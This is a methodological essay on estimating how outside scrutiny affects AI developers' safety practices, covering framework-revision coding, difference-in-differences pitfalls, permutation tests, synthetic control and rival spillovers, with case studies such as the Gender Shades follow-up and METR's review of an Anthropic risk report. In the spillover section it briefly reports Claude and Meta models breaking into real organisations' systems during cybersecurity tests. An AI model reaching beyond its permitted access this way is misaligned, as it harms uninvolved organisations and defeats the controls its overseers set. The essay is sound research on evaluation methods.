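Counting only the last row as silent gives the lenient rate, 30%. Counting the last two rows gives the strict rate, 64%. The strict rate is closer to what a reader needs to know, because an announcement that testing rules have changed does not show whether they became stricter. Both rates depend on how finely one divides the text. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

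Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all changes loosened an existing commitment. Meta's revision, for example, added 57 commitments and loosened 11. The 75% is good evidence that companies loosen existing promises more often than they tighten them, but it does not show that the frameworks became weaker overall. Whether they did depends on how much the lost and new commitments matter, which Zhu did not measure.

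Companies were also more often silent about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, 70% of weakened commitments were silent, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Weakened commitments had the higher rate in seven of the eight revisions. If either direction were equally likely, this would happen in at least seven of eight revisions about 3.5% of the time. Zhu does not infer that companies hid the changes deliberately, since the people who write announcements may be keener to describe new ideas.

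### How far to trust the coding

An AI model did the first round of coding, and no person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu wrote the rules, reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest. The same model then repeated the coding three times, and fresh copies of it coded the disputed entries again without seeing the earlier answers. After these checks, Zhu revised 125 decisions about whether a company had announced a change. Of these, 84 went from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate but did not change the strict rate.

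Two other models coded a sample of 50 entries. Their coding closely matched Zhu's on which changes were important and whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less closely on whether the company had announced the change. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict rate. On this sample, the other models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

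All the models belonged to Anthropic's Claude family, so they may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's own framework was also part of the study. There is no evidence that the models favoured it, but using another company's models as coders would be a useful check, and using human coders would be a better one. For now, the finding that companies fail to identify many changes is more certain than the exact rates.

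The silent revision rate is a useful outcome for a natural experiment because it does not depend on how many reporters are watching. Zhu has already used it to compare revisions before and after California's SB 53 took effect. But a company may go a year without revising its framework, so a short loss of news coverage could end before there is a revision to measure. The rate is also easy to lower. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its framework for five of its seven revisions, and Zhu gives those revisions a rate of zero because a marked-up copy shows every edit. Marked-up copies help readers, but a company could publish them while weakening every commitment.

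### Which measures are hardest to improve for show

The table ranks these measures and a few alternatives from hardest to easiest for a company to improve without becoming safer. The order is a matter of judgement. The last column covers only how scrutiny affects the measure directly, not how it affects the measure by changing the company's conduct.

| Measure | How a company could improve it for show | Does it change just because more people are looking? |
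|---|---|---|
| Faults found in a fixed amount of unannounced testing | Train the model on tests it is likely to face | No, if the testing stays the same |
| Time taken to fix faults that outsiders report | Fix the reported example but not its cause | Slightly, if outsiders start to report different kinds of fault |
| Days of testing before release | Relabel other work as safety testing | No |
| Share of commitments weakened or removed | Keep strong wording and ignore it | No |
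| Safety Index grade | Publish better policies and answer the survey | Yes, through news reports |
| Silent revision rate | Publish a marked-up copy | No |
| Transparency Index and White House scores | Publish more about unchanged practices | No |
| Number of recorded incidents | Look for fewer problems | Yes |

Recorded incidents come last because a company can reduce them by becoming less careful. Anthropic, for example, would have one fewer break-in on record if it had not assembled transcripts for METR. Incident counts are still worth collecting because some incidents do serious harm. But a researcher should also record who found each incident, when it happened and how hard people were looking.

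A study could use only the first four measures. Unannounced testing would be the main outcome, since it comes closest to measuring how safe the product is. Time to fix faults shows how a company responds to outsiders. The number of days spent on testing reflects work that outsiders normally cannot see, but it is the hardest measure to obtain because someone would have to check the company's internal records. Changes in companies' commitments are the easiest to collect. Using only four outcomes would also reduce the correction needed for multiple statistical tests.

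The researcher should also choose the companies, set the amount of testing and write the rules for coding documents in advance. The coders should not know which companies lost or gained scrutiny or, where possible, which version of a framework came first. People should code at least a sample of the documents, and the researcher should report how often they agree with any AI coders.

Testing tools will improve during the study, as they did in Project Glasswing. If the new tool finds 40% of faults instead of 20%, the researcher should run it on the old model as well as the new one. In the earlier example, it would find 40 of the old model's 100 faults and 32 of the new model's 80, which correctly shows that faults fell by 20%. The researcher would need to arrange for developers to keep old models available for this.

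The same approach works for indexes. If the Transparency Index had scored companies on both the old and new indicators in 2025, readers could have seen how much of the 17-point fall came from the change of indicators. Anyone who revises an index could do this for one edition with modest extra work.

Data collection also has to begin before the change in scrutiny, and researchers can't expect a year's notice of an event such as the closure of a newspaper that covers AI developers. They can often recover framework versions and repair dates afterwards from archives and from the people who reported the faults. But they can't run an unannounced test on a model as it was before the closure unless the developer has kept a copy, so regular testing would have to start now, before anyone knows which change in scrutiny it will help to study.

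## Estimating the effect with a dozen companies that react to one another

Suppose that a researcher has several years of such data on twelve AI developers, and that a coverage shock then hits one or two of them. The usual way to estimate the effect is a regression that extends difference-in-differences to many companies and years:

*yᵢₜ* = *αᵢ* + *λₜ* + *δDᵢₜ* + *εᵢₜ*

Here *yᵢₜ* is the outcome for company *i* in year *t*, such as its average days of safety testing per model. The company effect *αᵢ* is constant over time and absorbs lasting differences between companies, such as size or culture. The year effect *λₜ* absorbs anything that moves all the companies equally in a given year. *Dᵢₜ* is 1 once a company's scrutiny has changed and 0 otherwise, so *δ* is the effect of the change. The error term *εᵢₜ* contains everything else. In the invented example of the newspaper closure, the treated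 companies had a company effect of 20 days, the year effect was −2 and *δ* was −4, which gives the 14 days they spent on testing after the closure.

*How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?* (Baker, Larcker and Wang, 2022) sets out the assumptions behind this regression. They include parallel trends, no anticipation, and non-interference, which means that one company's conduct does not depend on another company's scrutiny. AI developers may well violate all three. A dozen companies are also too few for the usual measures of statistical uncertainty to be reliable.

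### When shocks arrive in different years

Researchers often combine shocks from several years, as in the studies of newspaper closures and brokerage mergers. The regression estimate can then be wrong even if parallel trends holds exactly. The table below gives invented figures for days of testing at three developers that come under more scrutiny in different years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
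|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (scrutiny rises in year 2) | 20 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| B (scrutiny rises in year 3) | 20 | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| C (scrutiny rises in year 4) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 22 |

Without the extra scrutiny, all three companies would have tested for 20 days every year. The scrutiny adds 2 days in its first year, 6 in its second and 12 in its third, perhaps because it takes time to hire safety staff. The true effect, averaged over the six cases in which a company spent a year under extra scrutiny, is 5 days. The regression gives an estimate of −0.6 days, which would mean that scrutiny slightly reduced testing.

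The main problem arises in year 4, when C's scrutiny increases. C's testing rises by 2 days that year, but A's rises by 6 because the effect of A's earlier shock is still growing. The regression partly uses A as a comparison for C, and that comparison gives 2 − 6 = −4 days. A is a bad comparison because it no longer shows what C would have done without the extra scrutiny. In this example, each day of testing that scrutiny adds at A in year 4 lowers the overall estimate by 0.3 days.

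The bias disappears if the effect is immediate, constant and the same for every company. If scrutiny had added 2 days at once and nothing more later, the regression estimate would have been exactly 2 days. But Baker and colleagues think the most reasonable default is to assume that effects change over time, and that seems right for safety work.

Baker and colleagues also show that correcting the problem can overturn a published result. A 2010 study by Beck and colleagues found that income inequality fell by about 2% in American states that lifted restrictions on bank branches. Comparisons with states that had already lifted their restrictions made up 86% of the weight in that estimate. When Baker and colleagues removed these comparisons, the estimated effect was close to zero.

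The researcher can fix this by comparing each company only with companies whose scrutiny has not yet changed. In year 2, A has gained 2 days while B and C have gained none, so the estimate is 2. In year 3, only C is left for comparison. A has gained 6 days since year 1 and B has gained 2 since year 2, so the estimates are 6 and 2. No comparison company is left in year 4, and *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) advises dropping such periods. (*Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) works through the same pattern of three units and four periods.) All three estimates are correct, but the researcher cannot learn that the effect reaches 12 days in its third year.

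The stacked design that Li and colleagues used to study financial advisers is another version of this fix. All versions discard some comparisons, which usually makes the estimates less precise. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 regressions from 116 economics papers and found that two modern methods had standard errors 9% and 40% larger on average.

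Hull's main finding is that bad comparisons seldom matter much in economics. Switching methods changed the sign of the estimate in 12% to 15% of cases, partly by chance. The probability of a statistically significant estimate with the wrong sign was at most 2.4%. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same approach to 40 papers from business journals and found that the sign changed in 18% to 25% of cases. These changes were concentrated in studies where every unit was eventually treated or where units entered and left the data.

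Data on AI developers are likely to have both features. New developers appear, others stop building large models, and few will go for years without any change in scrutiny. Hull and Proserpio also left out estimates that depended on only a few units, which would probably have excluded many studies of twelve companies. The low error rate in economics is therefore little reassurance about studies of AI developers.

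When scrutiny changes on different dates at different companies, a researcher can leave out companies whose scrutiny never changes. If every large developer will eventually be audited, those audited early may differ little from those audited late. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) notes that random timing is more plausible among units that all eventually receive the treatment. The researcher would still need to know how the auditors chose the order.

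### One treated company among twelve

Statistical software reports a standard error for *δ* even if only one company is treated, but that standard error is almost meaningless. It should reflect how much the treated company's testing time would vary by chance, which the software normally estimates from differences among the treated companies. With only one treated company, there are no such differences. The regression fits that company's change exactly, so the usual formula treats its chance variation as zero.

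In *Inference with few treated units*, Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025) ran simulations with 100 comparison units and a treatment that had no effect. A test at the 5% level should find a significant effect 5% of the time. The test found one 84% of the time with one treated unit, 35% with two and 15% with five. More comparison units would not solve the problem, because it comes from having few treated units.

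A permutation test avoids this formula. The researcher first subtracts the average change at the other eleven companies from the treated company's change, then repeats the calculation as if each of the others, in turn, had been the treated one. If the real result is the largest of the twelve in the predicted direction, the *p*-value is 1/12, or 0.083. If it is the second largest, the *p*-value is 2/12.

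With one treated company among a dozen, the *p*-value cannot fall below 0.083, so no result can reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the developer triples its testing time after a shock. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that significance at that level requires at least 20 comparison units.

A second treated company lowers the smallest possible *p*-value from 1/12 to 1/66, because there are 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 ways to pick two companies from twelve.

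| Treated companies out of twelve | Ways to pick them | Smallest one-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 66 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 220 | 0.005 |

The *p*-value can be 1/66 only if both companies respond strongly. Suppose one has by far the largest change of all twelve, but the other is in the middle of the remaining eleven. Six pairs, including the real pair, then do at least as well as the real pair, so the *p*-value is 6/66, or 0.09. A researcher who adds a second company whose shock was much weaker may therefore gain nothing.

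The test also assumes that any of the twelve companies could equally well have been the treated one. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) warns that such tests perform poorly when treated units are systematically larger or smaller than the others. Suppose a start-up's testing time typically changes by ten days a year and the other developers' by two. If the start-up is the treated company and the shock has no effect, it will still have the largest change in the predicted direction more than a third of the time, instead of one time in twelve. If the treated company is instead a large developer with very stable practices, a real effect may look small next to the ordinary swings at start-ups.

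Alvarez and colleagues describe ways to adjust for size, but these need many comparison companies. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) proposes a test that allows for a few very different units. According to Alvarez and colleagues, the test needs many observations of each unit, and the researcher has to set a limit on how much more variable the treated unit is than the others. Another method lets the effect vary randomly between companies and does not use the comparison companies to judge how variable the treated ones are. However, it needs at least six treated companies to reach the 5% significance level.

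A permutation test is still useful when nobody picked the treated company at random. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) suggests treating it as a benchmark. If the result would be unremarkable even under random selection, the data contain no strong evidence of an effect unless the researcher makes other strong assumptions.

### Why more releases add little

Counting each model release separately would turn twelve developers with twenty releases each into 240 observations, but these would not be independent, because releases from the same company share its managers, safety staff and deadlines. If a new chief executive cuts testing in the year of the shock, all twenty of that company's releases will be affected, and none of them will help to separate the executive's influence from the effect of scrutiny.

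Suppose that company-wide events typically move a developer's testing time by 3 days from year to year, and that individual releases typically differ from the company's average by another 3 days. The total uncertainty, in days, is

√(3² + 3²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of releases. This is 4.2 days with one release, 3.1 with twenty and 3.0 with a thousand. Twenty releases thus provide about as much information as two independent ones would. Extra releases reduce only the part of the uncertainty that differs between releases.

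Having 240 releases also doesn't improve the permutation test. The shock hit the company as a whole, so the test has to reassign treatment for all of a company's releases together, and with one treated company the smallest possible *p*-value is still 1/12. A regression that treats the releases as independent may produce a very small standard error, but only because it ignores what releases from the same company have in common.

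### A weighted mix of other companies

Difference-in-differences usually gives every comparison company equal weight, even if some are on a very different path from the treated company. Synthetic control instead builds a weighted mix of comparison companies that matches the treated company before the shock. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The mix's behavior after the shock is used to estimate what the treated company would have done without the shock.

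In this invented example, the treated developer loses press coverage after year 3, and the table shows days of testing.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developer | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| Developer B | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Developer C | 28 | 34 | 40 | 46 |
| Mix of two-thirds B and one-third C | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 |

The mix matches the treated developer's testing time exactly in the first three years and then rises to 26 days, so the estimated effect is 22 − 26 = −4 days. An ordinary comparison with the average of B and C would give −5 days, because that average was already rising faster than the treated developer's testing time.

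The method cannot fit a company whose score is outside the range of the others' scores, because a weighted average is never higher than its highest component or lower than its lowest. In the Safety Index from summer 2026, for example, Anthropic had the highest score, so no weighted average of the other companies' scores could match it, and the company with the lowest score has the same problem. This is a serious limitation, because the developers that attract attention are often the most careful, the least careful or the largest. The researcher could match changes in the scores instead of their levels, but would then have to assume that companies at different levels would have changed by similar amounts.

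A close fit can also be misleading. With eleven comparison companies and only four years of data before the shock, the researcher chooses eleven weights to match four numbers. Some weighted mix of companies may match them by coincidence and then drift away from the treated company for reasons unrelated to scrutiny. Alvarez and colleagues explain that this overfitting makes the errors before the shock look too small, so an ordinary error afterwards looks like an effect. One remedy is to assume that the shock had no effect, choose the weights using all the years, and check whether the error in the last year still stands out.

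If shocks arrive at different times, each group of treated companies needs its own mix. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) extends the method to this case. The researcher can also run a permutation test by building a mix for every company, though the p-value still can't fall below 1/12.

Synthetic control doesn't correct for spillovers and may make the bias from them worse. It tends to give the most weight to companies that resemble the treated one, and those may be its closest rivals, which have the most reason to react to what happens to it.

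### When rivals react

Suppose new scrutiny of one developer raises its score on a fixed safety test by 10 points. Its eleven rivals fear they are next, as the neighbours of publicly fined workplaces may have done, and their scores rise by 6 points each. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the rivals' gain from the target's, which gives an effect of 4 points. Scrutiny actually raised the target's score by 10 points and the twelve companies' combined score by 76 (10 + 11 × 6), but a policymaker who saw only the estimate would think it had achieved little.

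Rivals can also react in the opposite direction. If evaluators spend more time on the target, its rivals may feel less pressure and let their scores fall by 3 points. The estimated effect would then be 13 points.

AI developers reacted to one another in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own test runs. Anthropic wrote that it began the review "in response to this incident". On 23 July, the day the review started, Anthropic found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during some tests, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

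This is unusually good evidence of a spillover, because the company named the cause and gave the dates. Members of Congress also pointed out in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the review began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. But the trigger was a rival's disclosure of a serious incident, and developers may react much less when a rival gains an evaluator or loses a reporter.

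A researcher who used Anthropic as a comparison company for OpenAI that summer would have wrongly treated Anthropic's decision to stop its tests, and its later improvements in monitoring and test security, as things that happened without the shock. Anthropic's recorded incidents also rose from zero to three within days, but the break-ins had happened earlier, so the rise was a detection effect that had spread from one company to the other. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, which greatly increased its chance of finding any others.

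Anthropic also came under scrutiny when the members of Congress complained in their letter that it had refused to provide information they had asked for. By August it was therefore a second treated company, and its later conduct combined its reactions to OpenAI's case and its own. For example, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that both companies paused some of their training within weeks of each other. Anthropic's pause followed incidents involving its own models, so it may not have been imitation.

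A shared supplier also makes the effect harder to estimate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that a Meta model also broke into a real company during a test. Meta blamed the contractor Irregular for mistakenly giving the model internet access, and Anthropic attributed its own three cases to the same misconfiguration. Irregular's fix presumably made tests safer at both companies, regardless of who was watching either of them. The article does not explain what prompted Meta's check, which may have been a response to its rivals' disclosures or a coincidence.

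### Bounding the spillover

If a researcher cannot find unaffected companies, a simple calculation shows how much spillovers might matter. Let *k* be the rivals' response as a share of the target's. The method reports (1 − *k*) times the true effect, so the true effect is the estimate divided by (1 − *k*). If the estimate is 4 points, the possibilities include:

| Rivals' response as a share of the target's | True effect on the target |
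|---|---|
| −25% (they become less careful) | 3.2 points |
| 0% | 4 points |
| 25% | 5.3 points |
| 50% | 8 points |
| 60% | 10 points |
| 75% | 16 points |

A researcher who is confident that rivals moved in the same direction as the target but less far can treat the estimate of 4 as a lower bound. An upper bound requires a limit on *k*, which has to come from other evidence, such as dated announcements, interviews or internal records. If rivals might have responded almost as strongly as the target, the data give no useful upper bound. An estimate of zero could mean either that nobody responded or that everyone responded equally.

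Companies with less reason to react make a better comparison group. They might sell to different customers, answer to different regulators and use different testing contractors. Suppose that the company under scrutiny improves by 10 points, its close rivals by 6 and more distant companies by 1. The estimated effect is 4 points when compared with the close rivals and 9 when compared with the distant companies. Comparing the two groups with each other gives an estimate of 5 points for the spillover to close rivals. Both estimates that use the distant companies are a point too low, because those companies' 1-point improvement was also a reaction.

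Distant companies, however, are less likely to have followed the same trend as the target. A Chinese developer may hardly notice an American inquiry, but it faces different laws, customers and limits on computing power. If the estimate grows when the researcher switches to distant companies, the reason may be a spillover or a worse comparison. A spillover is more likely if the distant companies' scores had moved in step with the target's for years before the shock and the close rivals' scores jumped just after it.

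The researcher should choose the groups in advance, using recorded links between companies such as shared contractors.

### Companies that act early

When companies expect a shock, part of its effect comes before the shock itself. The Federal Trade Commission sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026. Two weeks earlier, according to Brinsa, the New York Post had reported that the agency was drafting them and expected to send them within weeks. If the companies began improving their records the day that report appeared, comparing early October with November would miss part of the change.

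An earlier starting point avoids this, as it would for the Illinois audits, but the further back the researcher goes, the more time the companies have to diverge for other reasons. If the gap between the two groups was already widening by one day of testing each year, moving the starting point back two years adds two days of error.

### What earlier years can and cannot show

Researchers usually check for anticipation and diverging trends by plotting the gap between treated and comparison companies in each year before and after the shock. If the gap was widening steadily before the shock, the trends probably differed all along, while a change only in the last period before it suggests anticipation. These patterns can be hard to tell apart with yearly data and few companies.

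When shocks arrive in different years, bad comparisons can distort the plot as well. In one of Baker and colleagues' simulations, the companies had been on different trends and the treatment had no effect, but the standard plot looked flat before the treatment and showed an apparent effect several years after it. In another, the plot showed diverging trends that did not exist. The plot therefore needs the same correction as the main estimate.

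Even with a correct plot, researchers can easily miss a trend that matters. Suppose the gap widens by 1 day a year, or 3 days over three years, and the standard error of that 3-day change is 2 days. The researchers would have only about a 32% chance of finding a statistically significant trend. Otherwise, they would report no significant difference in earlier trends, even though the drift would keep adding a day of error every year after the shock.

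With one treated company among twelve, a permutation test of earlier trends can never reject at the 5% level, because its smallest possible *p*-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. The company therefore passes the test however far its trend had diverged from the others. It is more informative to report the largest earlier divergence that the data cannot rule out and compare it with the estimated effect.

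The researcher can also check the result with placebo dates, much as Heese and colleagues did for newspaper closures. This means repeating the analysis with a false, earlier date, using only data from before the real shock. If several false dates give effects as large as the real date does, ordinary fluctuations could explain the result.

For a single company, the researcher can compare the change after the shock with all its earlier changes. With 19 earlier quarters and one after the shock, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Alvarez and colleagues note that this approach requires the company's unexplained fluctuations to behave similarly over time. That is doubtful for an AI developer that grew from a few hundred employees to several thousand over those 20 quarters. Some developers have not existed that long.

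### How large a violation would change the answer

Because these tests are weak, it makes sense to ask how badly parallel trends would have to fail before the conclusion changed. The economists Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth developed a method for this. One version assumes that the yearly drift between the groups after the shock was at most *M* times the largest yearly drift before it. The researcher then reports the range of effects for several values of *M*.

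Suppose the gap between treated and comparison companies was −4, −3.5, −4.5 and −4 days in the four years before the newspaper closure, and −8 days in the year after. The gap changed by at most 1 day from one year to the next before the closure, and by 4 days after it.

| *M* | Largest drift allowed in the year after the closure | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 days | −4 |
| 1 | 1 day | −5 to −3 |
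| 2 | 2 days | −6 to −2 |
| 4 | 4 days | −8 to 0 |

The closure appears to have reduced testing unless the drift that year was at least four times as large as any in the earlier years. Drift that large would not occur in an ordinary year, but something unusual might have caused it, such as a price war that hit only the treated companies. Drift can accumulate, so the ranges widen over time. With *M* at 1, the range for the second year after the closure allows for 2 days of drift instead of 1.

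A second version suits cases where the gap between companies was already growing steadily. Suppose the gap had been changing by −1 day a year and then changed by −4 days. If the old trend would have continued without the closure, the closure accounts for only −3 days. If the trend could have changed by up to half a day a year in either direction, the effect is between −3.5 and −2.5 days.

These examples leave out sampling error, which would widen every range. That error is hard to estimate with very few companies, for the same reasons that ordinary standard errors are unreliable. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* suggests that researchers with few units can instead treat company-wide events, such as a new chief executive, as violations of parallel trends and include them in the range. This does not make the answer more certain, but it shows how much the result depends on the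 assumption that nothing else unusual happened to the treated company that year.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Scrutiny changed in different years, and the study uses the ordinary regression | Already treated companies may be acting as comparisons, so the estimate could even have the wrong sign |
| Scrutiny of every company eventually changed | The data cannot show the effect once no untreated company is left |
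| One treated company and a very small standard error | The standard error is almost certainly wrong |
| A permutation *p*-value of 0.083 with one treated company among twelve | This is the strongest result the test can give, but chance remains a realistic explanation |
| The treated company's results vary much more than the others' | The permutation test will find effects too often |
| Hundreds of model releases but only one or two treated companies | The study contains much less information than the number of observations suggests |
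| The synthetic mix does not match the treated company before the shock | A gap afterwards may be a continuation of the poor match |
| The mix matches perfectly, but over only a few periods | The match may be a coincidence |
| A comparison company changes its practices and cites the treated company's case | The estimate is too small if both moved in the same direction, and too large if they moved in opposite directions |
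| Treated and comparison companies share a contractor or regulator | Both may have changed for the same reason, with or without the shock |
| The gap starts to change just before the shock | Companies may have acted early, so the starting point should be earlier |
| Earlier trends show "no significant difference", but the margins of error are wide | The test may have missed a trend large enough to explain the result |
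| False dates give effects as large as the real one | Ordinary fluctuations could explain the result |
| A drift no larger than in earlier years would reduce the effect to zero | The study does not establish even the direction of the effect |

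## Judging the evidence on AI developers

Most of these warning signs appear in the evidence on AI companies. The closest thing to a controlled comparison dates from 2018 and concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The evidence on today's large developers is weaker. It consists mainly of one comparison of company documents before and after a new law, cases where outsiders found a fault and the company fixed it, and a record of companies loosening their promises while many people were watching.

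### The Gender Shades follow-up

In the Gender Shades audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested gender-guessing products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. The test photos showed members of parliament and were roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), adding Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

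| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.52% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.10% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 16.97% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.50% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.37% |

The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology* gives the 2017 figure for Microsoft, and Gizmodo gives those for Face++ and IBM.

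The study has two strengths. Both rounds used the same photos, so the error rates could not change just because more people were looking. The auditors had also picked the three companies for reasons such as market share, not because of bad records.

Its main weakness is in the last two rows. The average error rate at the named companies fell 22.5 percentage points, from 30.0% to 7.5%. A difference-in-differences estimate would subtract the drop at Amazon and Kairos, which is unknown because nobody tested them in 2017. Their drop was probably smaller. They averaged 26.9% in 2018, so an equal drop would mean that they had started at about 49%, roughly as bad as random guessing. But they could easily have improved by 10 points without being named, which would reduce the estimated effect of the audit to 12.5 points.

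Five companies is also a very small sample. All three named companies did better in 2018 than both unnamed ones, but there are ten ways to pick three companies from five, so a permutation test gives a *p*-value of 0.1 even for this perfect ordering. The unnamed companies had faced some scrutiny too. Raji and Buolamwini added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because police use of its software had come to light.

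Routine upgrades could explain some of the improvement, since 15 months passed between the tests. Errors fell most for darker-skinned women and by at most 0.3 percentage points for lighter-skinned men. This pattern is consistent with a targeted response, but any general upgrade would also have helped the other groups more, because the products already made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

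The companies' own announcements are better evidence. The auditors sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017. IBM released a new version 66 days later and Microsoft 189 days later, and both cited Gender Shades. The audit therefore probably at least sped up these changes. Face++ improved by more points than either, but it said little about the audit in English, so its reasons are harder to judge. Its new version came out one day after Microsoft's, which is too soon to be a response to that release.

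The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. The auditors had not shared the photos, but their paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM ran its own version, counting only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident, and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what the follow-up found.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provides a useful check on this. In October 2019 it tested three companies' software on photos of 80 celebrities, with tasks that included guessing gender and others. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of four groups (lighter- and darker-skinned men and women).

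| Company | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 points | 29.47 points |
| Amazon | 0.50 points | 29.10 points |
| Clarifai | 19.10 points | 11.21 points |

Microsoft and Amazon identified gender well in a new set of photos, so they had not just tuned their software to the old ones. Clarifai, which no earlier study had publicly audited, still had a large gender gap. But Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points in guessing age, which the earlier audits had not tested. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors examine publicly. This fits the earlier model of a company with one visible fault and one hidden one. However, there is again no earlier measurement, and the age gaps might have been even larger before the audits, so the figures do not show that work on gender came at the expense of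 work on age.

Amazon's result adds some support for the idea that naming a company in an audit has an effect. The first audit left Amazon out, and its error rate was 31.37% in August 2018. The follow-up named Amazon, which released a new version, and its gap was half a percentage point by October 2019. The two tests used different photos, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but Amazon went through the same sequence as the first three companies about a year later.

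Bias persisted in related products. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photos show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would stop selling the technology to police, at least for a time. Those decisions followed large protests over racial equality, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

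Gender guessing is also an unusually easy target for scrutiny. The fault can be described with one number, any customer can measure it, and the companies seem to have reduced it mostly with more varied training photos. Outsiders would find it much harder to measure how well a developer guards against a rare but severe misuse of its models.

### Framework revisions before and after SB 53

Zhu made a simple before-and-after comparison of eight revisions to the safety frameworks of developers of the most capable models. The dividing date was 1 January 2026, when the California law SB 53 took effect. Zhu compared the silent revision rate, which is the share of important changes that a company's own account does not identify. On the strict measure, the rate was 60% before the law took effect and 67% after.

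| Company | Silent changes before 2026 | Silent changes from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44 of 79 (56%) | 58 of 86 (67%) |
| Google DeepMind | 24 of 32 (75%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| OpenAI | 24 of 42 (57%) | No revision |
| Meta | No revision | 54 of 81 (67%) |
| Microsoft | No revision | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Naver | No revision | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| All | 92 of 153 (60%) | 160 of 239 (67%) |

Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from this. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both columns. Their rates moved in opposite directions, and their combined rate hardly changed, from 61% to 63%. Most of the seven-point rise therefore comes from the difference in the other companies included, with OpenAI in the first column and Meta, Microsoft and Naver in the second.

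Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. Of the 56 ways to pick three of the eight revisions, 16 (29%) give an average rate at least as low as that of the three revisions from before the law. The comparison also lacks a group of similar companies that the law did not affect, so it cannot separate the effect of SB 53 from the effects of anything else that changed around the start of 2026.

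By contrast, the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them fell from 78% to 72%. (These figures also include xAI's revisions.) Neither this fall nor the rise in silent changes is much evidence about the law, though supporters could quote the first and critics the second.

Even a reliable estimate would need careful interpretation, because SB 53 does not require developers to list their changes. A large developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could comply fully by explaining its general reasons, leaving readers to find most of the individual changes themselves.

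### A survey answer that was missing

Case studies can be better evidence of cause and effect than these averages because they sometimes show what an outsider said and what the company did next. One of the best documented cases concerns a claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The claim rested mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether Anthropic's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

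Five employees at first gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 participants thought the model was unlikely to meet the threshold and one had not answered. Anthropic's report also left out the word "modest", which made the survey's result sound slightly stronger than it was.

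METR began its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and finished on 27 April. It then published two versions of the review, one covering the report as Anthropic first released it and the other assuming that Anthropic would correct both points. In May, METR said that it expected these corrections and would publish a further review if the revised report differed in ways that mattered.

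The pair of reviews is useful because readers can see what the outside scrutiny was expected to change. METR did the same in March for Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, reviewing one version from 11 February and another from 3 March. But in an earlier pilot in 2025, METR saw drafts, and both the company's report and the review went through several revisions, so an outsider cannot tell from the final documents how much of the improvement was due to METR.

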